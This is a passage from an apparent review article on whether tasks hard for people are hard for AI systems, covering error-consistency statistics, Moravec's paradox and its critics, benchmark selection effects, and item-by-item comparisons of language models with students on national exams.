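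Kordi and colleagues compared such labels with difficulties they had estimated from thousands of language models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the correlation for answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be easier for the models. The labels didn't agree consistently with one another either. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their results support this for people's judgments of difficulty, but the study has no data on how often people fail these items.

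A poor difficulty label can make good agreement between people and machines look weak. Suppose a grade tag correlates at 0.5 with how often people fail, and its errors are unrelated to what makes machines fail. A machine that found the same items hard as people do would then correlate with the tag at only 0.5, and a real agreement of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. Collecting more tags of the same kind doesn't help, because the tag may be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Coarseness is a smaller problem, because a label with only three equally common levels can still reach a ρ of 0.94 if it puts every item in the correct third.

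Word length can also track difficulty for one solver but barely for the other. In Tuck and Verma's puzzles, small models found long words at a rate up to 71 times lower than short ones, while people's rate was only 1.3 times lower. Using length as a substitute for human difficulty would have wrongly suggested that people and small models struggle with the same words. Measured solve rates also need care, because the Spelling Bee offers optional hints and the published rates include people who used them.

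### Error consistency

Spearman's ρ needs a solve rate for each item, and so many attempts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for two solvers who attempt each item once. They call it error consistency, and it applies Cohen's kappa (κ), an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

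Observed agreement is the share of items that both solvers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach by chance if their errors were unrelated, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail exactly the same items.

The correction for chance matters most when both solvers are good. If each is right 90% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.85 gives a κ of only 0.03/0.18, about 0.17. On 1,000 items, each solver would fail 100, and 25 of these would be the same items, compared with 10 by chance and 100 if both failed exactly the same items.

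Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a rate of copying when two solvers are equally accurate. A κ of 0.17 is what one would get if the second solver copied the first one's result, right or wrong, on 17% of items and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

The maximum possible κ is lower when the two solvers differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time must disagree on at least 35% of items, so κ cannot exceed about 0.15 even if the model fails only items that the person also fails. If one solver makes no mistakes, κ is 0, unless the other is also perfect, in which case κ is undefined. A low κ can therefore mean that the solvers fail on different items or that one is much better.

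The measure is also noisy. When Klein and colleagues simulated data with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used κ to compare people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. In the largest experiment, with 1,280 images, each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and only the shape counted as correct. The average κ between two people was 0.33. The average κ between a network and a person was 0.08 for AlexNet, from 2012, and 0.07 for both ResNet-50, a widely used network, and CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the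 visual system of primates. The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.71. On these images, agreement with people had not improved over eight years of better classifiers, and the networks failed on much the same images as one another.

Unequal accuracy probably explains some of that gap. Most networks of the time classified mainly by texture, so they misclassified many of these images that people got right, which limits how high κ could go. That doesn't explain why the networks agreed so closely with one another. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021) found a likely reason in the training data. On sketches, two networks with different designs but the same training images had a κ of 0.74, while two with the same design but different training images had a κ of 0.44.

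That study covered 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but on 12 of them the more accurate models were no closer to people in which images they got wrong. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, more accurate models made more human-like errors. Models trained on hundreds of millions of images, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, did especially well on these five.

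Later models agreed more closely with people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the highest error consistency with people up to that time, for a very large network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models combining vision with language made errors more like people's than did classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test with new kinds of distortion, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Only one person saw each image, so the test can't show how close 0.45 is to the level of agreement between people.

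Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and found that people agreed with one another more than with the models. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many claims that one model is more human-like than another lack support.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped the same images by how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They left out the most extreme distortions, on which people were guessing and hardly agreed with one another. They averaged κ with a second measure, how often two solvers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category, and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people. Models trained on images and text agreed with people most overall, but still far less than people agreed with one another. Convolutional networks were more human-like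 than patch-based transformers on mildly distorted images and less human-like on heavily distorted ones.

The gap between people and these models is well established, but its size is uncertain because dividing by human agreement doesn't correct for differences in accuracy. The image-and-text models in the 2026 study were versions of CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022), so its results don't show how the chatbots of 2026 would compare with people.

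### What a good comparison reports

- who the people were, how many attempted each item, and under what time limit and with what help
- which models attempted the items, on what date, with what instructions and how many runs per item
- how the testers chose the items, and whether either side's failures influenced the choice
- the accuracy of each group and the share of items that nearly everyone solved or nearly everyone failed
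- the reliability of both orderings, or at least the agreement between people on the same items
- the correlation within each task as well as over the pooled set, with a confidence interval and before any correction for noise
- for any difficulty proxy, how well it matches measured failures on a sample of the items

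## Moravec's paradox and the case against it

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec's paradox grew out of disappointing early results in robotics. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 researchers had programs that proved geometry theorems, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table,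 and often failed.

Marvin Minsky, who ran one of those projects at MIT with Seymour Papert, describes it in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. A robot that stacked children's blocks needed hundreds of small programs, and even keeping it from reusing blocks already in the tower proved complicated. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the early researchers had taken intelligence to mean whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess. In the 1980s he set out to build robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning component. The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the idea most sweepingly in 1994, writing that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that hard problems are easy and easy problems are hard.

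Moravec compared two groups of skills, but Pinker's version covers every task. It also leaves open how human difficulty relates to machine difficulty. On a strong reading, tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. On a weak reading, the two kinds of difficulty are nearly unrelated, with a Spearman correlation close to 0.

Striking examples can't show which of these readings is right. Even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for machines, the two difficulty rankings would order about half of all pairs of tasks differently, so anyone who looked for reversals would find plenty.

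### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. His argument has six steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving.
2. Natural selection therefore organised large parts of the brain efficiently for seeing and moving.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain is not well organised for it.
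4. People take seeing and walking for granted because everyone can do them without conscious effort, and they admire reasoning because it is laborious.
5. The difficulty of building a skill into a machine depends on how much processing the skill requires, and people don't notice the processing that their brains do efficiently.
6. So the skills that seem easiest to people tend to be the hardest to build, and the skills that seem hard may not be.

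Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the human retina and ten trillion to match the whole brain. A leading supercomputer of the day could do a billion. In arithmetic, by contrast, he estimated that an average computer was already a million times more powerful than a person.

The fourth step is the best supported, and it doesn't depend on evolution, because Minsky reached the same conclusion by writing programs. The inference that a skill is hard because it is old is much weaker. Animals have sensed how bright their surroundings are for hundreds of millions of years, and a light meter does it with one cheap component. Selection has had time to produce something complicated for an old skill, but that doesn't mean the skill needs it.

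Moravec also weakened his own conclusion about reasoning when he wrote in *Mind Children* that deliberate reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If that is right, a machine without this knowledge should reason well only on tasks that don't require it, such as checkers.

### Erdil's refinement

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) agrees that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He instead uses an argument about how little information the genome can hold to identify the tasks at which the brain still has better algorithms than machines.

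The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each stored one byte, they would hold 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per base pair it would be 750 megabytes, but the brain's total would still be more than 100,000 times larger. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of each connection. They can specify the brain's layout, its learning rule and some basic instincts. On this view, evolution produced a learning system, and each person learns the rest from experience.

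Erdil then compares that training with the training of AI systems. He estimates that the brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, which comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ over the first 30 years or so of life. Leading AI systems are trained with at least as many operations and on far more data. He argues that if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks.

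He expects those to be tasks that are old and in which doing better greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but he suggests it faced little selection, because being good at it helps an animal little when those around it are bad at it. The reasoning skills that separate people from chimpanzees are too recent.

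Erdil adds to Moravec's account of why this surprises people by arguing that they judge a skill by how much better the best performers are than the median person. Heavy evolutionary selection leaves little variation, so nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, whereas one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore proposes a rule of thumb that the wider the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the sooner machines will automate the task.

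He calls this one signal among many, and it fails badly on some tasks. Nearly every adult can play tic-tac-toe without losing, so the gap between players is tiny. The rule therefore implies late automation, but a short program plays the game perfectly. Record producers differ enormously in how many hits they pick, which implies early automation, but no machine picks hits reliably.

Erdil opens by saying that human difficulty correlates weakly at best with machine difficulty, but he ends by arguing against the view that the two are unrelated. These claims are compatible if, as he believes, brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. Tasks with similar evolutionary histories should then rank similarly in difficulty for both, and the correlation would disappear only in a mix of tasks with very different histories.

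### Which work came first

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate four kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art, where buyers don't need the artist to be human
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, where he expected AI to make managers more productive and not to replace them

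He expected machines to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Thirty years earlier, Pinker had similarly predicted that stock analysts and petrochemical engineers were at risk and that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. Phone menus and booking websites have since taken over part of the receptionist's job.

Mathematics has gone as Erdil predicted. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) take recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers.

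There is also some evidence from the labour market. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. The fall was steepest where AI does the work rather than just assisting the worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers may be better protected by knowledge they picked up on the job and find hard to put into words.

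Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec expected. In 1991 he forecast general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, first in factories and then in homes, where some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He thought they would need about a billion operations per second. Erdil estimates that a single data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100, has roughly the raw processing power of a brain, so Moravec's computing requirement is no longer an obstacle.

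Factories had more than four million industrial robots by 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most repeat programmed movements in a workspace laid out for them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) cites the federation as a source for AI's limited success with precision tasks in manufacturing, logistics and healthcare.

Household robots are at an earlier stage. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that a remote human operator could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. The main obstacle may be control rather than hardware. For *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of robot problem-solving with everyday objects such as cups and sponges, three people remotely controlled simulated robots and completed all 60 sampled tasks, with two minutes per attempt. A program that fails one of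 these tasks is therefore choosing the wrong movements, at least in simulation, where nothing wears out and touch matters less than in a real kitchen.

Driving is the main exception, since it depends on perception and continuous control. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago and that driverless cars and trucks are now in service. He describes the cars as much safer than human drivers.

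The broad order fits Erdil's forecast so far, but this is weak evidence for his explanation. By the end of 2024, chatbots were already writing code and stories while robots struggled with laundry, so someone could have made the same forecast by extending existing trends, without considering evolution.

### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan calls the paradox neither true nor useful. His main complaint is that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. He argues that people who say the paradox holds are thinking only of tasks that interest AI researchers, which leaves out two large groups. One group is easy for people and machines alike, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers automate thousands of such tasks without remark. The other is hard for both, such as predicting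 stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few researchers work on it because there is so little progress to report. (He also lists NP-complete problems here, which is too broad, since programs solve many large instances of them.)

Before *Mind Children* appeared, Allen Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and that the functions people share with animals are hard. He traced the myth to a division among researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. Those who worked on problem-solving regarded pattern recognition as intellectually trivial, and researchers in the two areas ended up in different university departments. Newell was not neutral, since he had co-written some of the first problem-solving programs, but his account suggests that the paradox partly reflects how researchers divided up the work.

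Narayanan also objects that reasoning was never easy for machines in general. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a small world with completely specified rules. Such programs broke down on real problems, where reasoning depends on common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning. He thinks feedback may matter more. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one, but nobody can score millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

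The AI results in mathematics count against any claim that machine reasoning works only in toy domains such as stacking blocks. But they don't settle the dispute with Narayanan, because proofs can be checked step by step, which provides the kind of feedback he considers important. Comparable success at running a company or arguing a case in court would be much stronger evidence against him.

Computer vision is Narayanan's best counterexample to the evolutionary argument. Vision is one of the oldest and most heavily selected skills, so by that argument it should have been among the last that machines acquired. People used to cite it alongside robotics as proof of the paradox. Then, around 2012 and 2013, neural networks running on graphics chips improved dramatically at recognising objects in photographs, and software now does this routinely. He adds that the main scientific ideas dated from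 the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, and that researchers had to wait for suitable hardware.

Erdil could reply that vision still took machines about sixty years longer than long multiplication, and that image classifiers still make different errors from people on distorted pictures. That is fair as history, but in 2011 nobody could have used how long ago vision evolved to predict that the breakthrough was a year or two away. We can't use the evolutionary age of manual skill to predict when robots will acquire it either. Narayanan concludes that it is false comfort to assume that jobs requiring manual skill are safe for a long time.

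His argument shows that the usual examples don't establish the paradox, but not that it is false. As he says, all four groups contain endless tasks, so the correlation between human and machine difficulty depends on how one samples them. Until someone specifies a population of tasks, such as all paid work or everything an adult does in a week, the strong reading is neither true nor false.

### How selection creates an inverse relation

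Neglecting tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can produce a negative correlation where none exists. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each combination of easy and hard, so that the correlation between human and machine difficulty is 0. If researchers discuss all 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 5 of the 25 in each matched group, the correlation among the 60 tasks they discuss is about −0.67.

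| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 5 of 25 kept | 25 kept |
| Hard for people | 25 kept | 5 of 25 kept |

Score each task 0 for easy and 1 for hard, once for people and once for machines. If each matched group has *a* tasks and each mismatched group has *b*, the correlation between the two scores simplifies to

(a − b) / (a + b)

With a = 5 and b = 25, this is −20/30, or about −0.67. The tasks themselves have not changed, and the strong inverse relation comes entirely from leaving out 40 of them. Keeping 10 of each matched group instead of 5 would give −0.43.

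The same filter can make a positive correlation look negative. With 35 tasks in each matched group and 15 in each mismatched one, the true correlation is 0.4. If researchers keep all the mismatched tasks but only one in five of the matched ones, 7 remain in each matched group, and the correlation becomes (7 − 15)/22, or −0.36. Someone who sees only the filtered list can't tell whether the correlation in the full set is negative, zero or moderately positive.

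Benchmark makers also filter questions, keeping only those that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of 2,500 questions written by specialists, is a well-known example. Its makers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Applying that rule to the 100 tasks above removes the 50 that are easy for machines. The remaining 50 are all hard for machines, so machine difficulty no longer varies and the correlation can't be calculated.

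People can draw different conclusions from such benchmarks depending on what they compare them with. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard for nearly all people as well, so they belong to one of the groups that Narayanan says researchers ignore. Wu and colleagues also kept questions that a strong model failed, but theirs were about everyday errands. Comparing the errand questions with the medical licensing questions that most models pass suggests a perfect inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, while comparing them with Humanity's Last Exam suggests that machines fail whether or not people find the question hard.

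The filter also picks out questions on which models were unlucky. Suppose five models each have a 30% chance of solving any of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent. All five fail a given question with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%, so about 170 questions pass the filter. On a fresh attempt, each model would solve about 30% of these. Some of the rise in scores after a benchmark comes out can therefore happen without better models.

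### Tests on sets of tasks

Nobody has yet run the test Narayanan describes on a representative sample of tasks. Several recent studies compare people and models on tasks chosen for other purposes, and their results don't support the strong reading as a general rule.

Wang and colleagues gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families: reaching 24 with four numbers, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on a board, Minesweeper and Sudoku. The puzzles were easy enough for people and models to solve reliably, so the researchers estimated difficulty from how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning, rather than from failures.

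Within a family of puzzles, the average correlation between people and a model was between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as between two models. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and a model was between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The negative sign therefore depends on which five families the researchers chose. Erdil would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if longer puzzles took everyone more effort and each solver had its own weak family.

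In long office-style jobs, tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for machines. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests programs that operate a computer, compared the scores of five models with people's predictions of how hard each task would be for a person. The models did badly on 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people, 57.4% of those rated medium and 44.4% of those rated easy. Still, the failures on tasks rated easy are the kind Moravec had in mind.

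*CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people see, believe or want, reports similarly mixed results. On most of its tasks, models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. On tasks about what a character can perceive, the experts always agreed, but the models scored below 30%. Agreement between two experts is a rough proxy for difficulty, though, because people can also disagree when a question is ambiguous.

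Economists use tedious tasks to make participants in experiments work for their pay, and they chose these tasks without AI research in mind. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on tasks of this kind. Accuracy was 100% on addition, which economists treat as mentally demanding. The models struggled on three tasks, including counting zeros, which economists treat as less demanding, and Sudoku, which many people also find hard. In this small set, addition and counting zeros show a reversal of the kind Moravec described, while Sudoku fits neither half of his claim.

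Schaal's study was much larger, covering more than 19,000 task statements from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. Three language models rated each task on four factors from Erdil's theory, including how much people vary at it and how much training data exists. Management, STEM and science were rated the most open to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. This agrees with Erdil's forecast, but the agreement was almost guaranteed, because the factors came from his theory and nobody measured whether a machine could do the tasks. Schaal also concedes that examples in the models' instructions may have influenced the ratings.

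Researchers could still run a real test by drawing a few hundred tasks at random from a list like O\*NET, having workers and machines attempt each one, and counting the failures. This sample would also be biased, but in the opposite direction from the one Narayanan describes. Employers stopped paying people to add long columns of numbers by hand once computers could do it, so a list of present-day jobs leaves out some of Moravec's best examples.

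## Item-by-item comparisons on examinations

Exam boards routinely measure how hard questions are for people. They often try a new question on hundreds or thousands of students before it counts towards anyone's result, and record how many get it right. Language models can take many of the same exams, because most of the questions are text with one correct answer. Exams are therefore the best place to compare, item by item, what is hard for people with what is hard for machines, although they cover only a narrow part of what people can do.

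### Twenty-one models on four exams

Li and colleagues made the fullest comparison of this kind in December 2025. They used the 667 medical licensing questions and 793 Cambridge reading questions, plus 1,338 SAT questions on reading and writing and 1,385 on maths. They tested 21 models, from Meta's Llama 2 (2023) to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). Each model answered without seeing the correct option or any worked examples.

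Li and colleagues correlated the models' Rasch difficulties with the students' difficulties. They also defined two rates, one for each direction in which the orderings can differ. The savant rate is the share of questions that more than 90% of the models solved, among the third that were hardest for students. The brittleness rate is the share that fewer than half of the models solved, among the third that were easiest for students. The accuracy column below averages the 21 models' scores.

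| Exam | Average model accuracy | ρ with students | Saturated items | Savant rate | Brittleness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 89% | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 76% | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 79% | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 83% | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

In the medical set, about 156 of the 222 questions that students found hardest (70.4%) were each solved by at least 19 of the 21 models. If students' difficulty had nothing to do with the models' difficulty, this share, the savant rate, would equal the share for the whole set, which is 75.6%. For the other two thirds of the questions, the share works out at about 78%. So the questions that students found hardest were only slightly harder for the models.

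On the other three exams, the savant rate is about 60% of the saturated share, so questions that were hard for students were clearly less likely to be ones that nearly every model solved. The correlations of 0.30 to 0.39 fit this.

One plausible reason for the difference is that medical students often miss a question because they don't know a fact, while that fact probably appeared many times in the training data of a model trained on much of the medical literature. Questions about rare facts therefore reveal differences among students but few among models. In maths, each extra step in a problem gives both students and models another chance to make a mistake.

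### Which way the mismatch runs

Almost no questions were easy for students and hard for most models. Based on the brittleness rates, this was true of none of the 222 easiest medical questions, about one of 264 in the Cambridge set, none in SAT reading and writing, and about six of 460 in SAT maths. The SAT figures are approximate because the labels easy, medium and hard don't divide the questions into exact thirds. But each exam had dozens of questions that were hard for students and easy for nearly all the models.

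Some of this gap comes from the different thresholds behind the two rates. An item counts as savant only if at least 90% of the models answer it correctly, and as brittle only if more than half get it wrong, and these models rarely failed. They failed about 11% of all attempts on the medical questions, so at most a fifth of those questions could have been missed by 11 or more models. But none of the questions that were missed by that many models were among the easiest for students.

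The rates also describe the models as a group, so they may not reflect one model's unusual failures. The small reasoning model o4-mini scored 78.0% on the medical questions, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 86.8%. So o4-mini failed at least 59 questions that GPT-3.5 solved. If most other models solved them, these failures would hardly change β and wouldn't count towards the brittleness rate.

Exams also leave out many of the tasks on which models fail and people don't. Li and colleagues removed SAT reading and writing questions that depended on a figure, and none of the four exams has a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the clock and car wash tests. It shows that exam questions that are easy for people are also easy for most models.

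GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Newer models would presumably solve more of these questions, leaving fewer failures from which to estimate how the questions rank in difficulty.

### School tests in the United States and Britain

When models rarely fail, one way to compare which questions are hard for them and which are hard for people is to look at the probability they give the right answer. A model may answer two questions correctly but give the right option a probability of 99% on one and 60% on the other. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether 18 freely downloadable models of various sizes gave the right answer a higher probability on questions that more students had solved.

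They took 549 questions on reading, history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's test of school pupils, and 504 Cambridge reading questions. They put each question to each model four times, with each option appearing once in every position, and averaged the results, because models often favour an option for its position. They also softened the models' probabilities, which were much more lopsided than the spread of students' answers, by the amount that brought each model closest to the students on those same questions.

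Agreement was highest on Cambridge questions for intermediate learners of English, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. These are Pearson correlations, not Spearman's, but the questions were all at one level of English, so a wide spread from beginner to advanced didn't inflate them. Correlations on the American tests were weaker and changed a lot from grade to grade. Larger models didn't agree with students more than small ones did.

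On some sets of fourth-grade history questions the correlation was negative, so models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that pupils found harder. The reversal may be real, but Säuberli and colleagues ran many comparisons on small sets, and about one in twenty should pass their significance test by chance.

They also compared which wrong answers models and students favoured, since a model may find the same questions hard as students do but lean towards different wrong options. Only a few very large models beat a simple rule that gave all three wrong options the same probability, and only on the Cambridge questions for intermediate learners. So even where models were unsure on roughly the questions students found hard, their uncertainty was little help in predicting which mistakes students would make.

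### Brazil's university entrance exam

Millions of Brazilians take the ENEM each year to apply for university, and the government publishes every candidate's answers without names. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used the 2022 exam to compare candidates with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text.

Their data on candidates show how stable the human order of difficulty can be. They divided candidates into eight groups by family background, and average accuracy rose from 47% in the least advantaged group to 77% in the most advantaged. Yet in every group, languages were the easiest of the four subjects, followed by humanities, maths and natural sciences. The Rasch model assumes this kind of agreement within a population, and the data show it at least for whole subjects.

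The models did resemble the candidates in being weak at maths and natural sciences. All three answered fewer than a third of the maths questions correctly. But each model had to reply with a single token, so it couldn't write out any working. A person who had to answer at once would also do badly at maths. Models that can reason at length before answering would do far better, so this weakness reflects the models of that time and how Locatelli and colleagues tested them.

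In one study, the models' answers didn't resemble those of any group of candidates. They looked closer to those of wealthier candidates, but mostly because both the models and these candidates answered more questions correctly.

### Mathematics contests

The Kangaroo is an international maths contest for schoolchildren. *M3Kang* (2026) uses results for each of 114 problems to compare models with more than 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 who took part in Catalonia in 2024. On text-only problems, models' scores tended to fall as the problems got harder for people. On problems with pictures, most models did better at the higher difficulty levels than at the lower ones, and this pattern was strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

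Among these exam studies, problems with images give the clearest sign of tasks that are easier for people and harder for machines. This may be because many lower-level picture problems depend on counting objects or comparing shapes, while harder ones can be turned into algebra once the solver has understood the picture. If so, models have trouble reading the pictures rather than solving the problems.

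Pupils aged 10 and 18 don't all attempt the same problems, so their solve rates can't be combined into a single human ranking of difficulty unless the groups share some problems or someone puts the rates on a common scale. A problem that half of the youngest pupils solve may be far easier than one that half of the oldest solve.

The Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, numbers its problems roughly in order of difficulty. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) describes a test of language models on problems written in the same style. The models did worst at levels 5 and 6, as expected, but did better at level 4 than at level 3. The summary suggests that people may overrate the difficulty of problems that need long calculations or a lot of knowledge, which models handle well. But it also reports the same anomaly in results from the real Putnam. If students also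 find level 4 easier than level 3, the models agree with the students and the level numbers are wrong.

### China's gaokao and the Rasch curve

The gaokao is China's university entrance exam. Examiners write new questions each year while shut off from the outside world, so a model released before the exam can't have seen them in training. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave the June 2024 papers to models that were already public and had 54 experienced teachers grade the written answers without telling them that a machine had produced them.

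The models scored about as well on the last question of an exam paper as on the first, although the last is meant to be much harder. Lei and colleagues then fitted the Rasch curve, which predicts that scores fall smoothly as difficulty rises. The fit had an R² of −0.23, which means the curve predicted the models' scores worse than giving every question the average score would have. The models also scored very differently on questions of about the same difficulty.

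This is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' results because the difficulty values don't come from students. They combine experts' ratings with a ranking based on pairwise comparisons of the questions, partly judged by language models. Lei and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.94 between these values and the experts' ratings, but experts can misjudge what students find hard. The teachers also disagreed about how to grade some of the models' answers, which were often wrong in ways that students' answers are not, and this disagreement adds noise to the scores.

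### Difficulty labels against thousands of models

By contrast, Kordi and colleagues' November 2025 study had very good measurements of machine difficulty but only labels for human difficulty. Between 4,354 and 5,870 language models had attempted each of its six benchmarks, which cover school science, word problems, competition maths, university subjects, logic puzzles and long mystery stories.

The labels included grades, ratings, lengths, step counts and the kind of thinking a question requires. Their correlations with machine difficulty ranged from −0.28 to 0.56, but most were below 0.3. Question length was one of the better predictors for the logic puzzles, at 0.42, but a weak one elsewhere.

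Some of the low figures arise because the problems covered a narrow range of difficulty. Those taken from MATH, a set of competition problems, all came from the hardest of the five levels its makers assigned. The correlation of −0.08 between difficulty and the number of steps therefore shows that step counts don't sort very hard problems among themselves, but not whether they would separate the hardest level from the easiest.

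Their examples show that a question's grade label may not match how hard it is for models. A third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of its benchmark for language models, and two models with more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about why a dam can harm a river is in the easiest tenth. Another question, labelled high school, asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a margin of error of at most 2.5%. The calculation gives 1,536.6, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. The label doesn't show whether teenagers choose 1,536 less often than models do.

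Kordi and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate disagreement, so they don't show how common it is. Most models on the leaderboard were older and much weaker than GPT-5. Weak models fail often enough to give every question a usable difficulty, but the resulting ranking of questions may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### Models as forecasters of students' difficulty

Someone who can solve a question may still misjudge how hard others will find it, so Li and colleagues separately gave each model questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult students would find them. The correlation between these predictions and students' results averaged 0.28 over all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the newer GPT-5 and 0.04 for the smaller Llama 2 model.

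Li and colleagues conclude that models' own failures match students' difficulty even less well than the models' forecasts of that difficulty do, but this is true of the better forecasters and not of the average one. Averaged over the 21 models, the correlation between forecasts and students' difficulty was 0.13 for medicine, 0.30 for Cambridge reading, 0.29 for SAT reading and writing and 0.41 for SAT maths. Each is within about 0.02 of the correlation for the models' failures on the same exam.

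The comparison is also uneven, because the figures for failures are based on one ordering pooled from all 21 models, while the figures for forecasts are for one model at a time. Pooling reduces noise, and when Li and colleagues averaged the SAT maths forecasts of the 14 models that forecast best, the correlation rose to 0.66. They chose those models by their accuracy on the same questions, so the correlation would probably be lower on a new exam.

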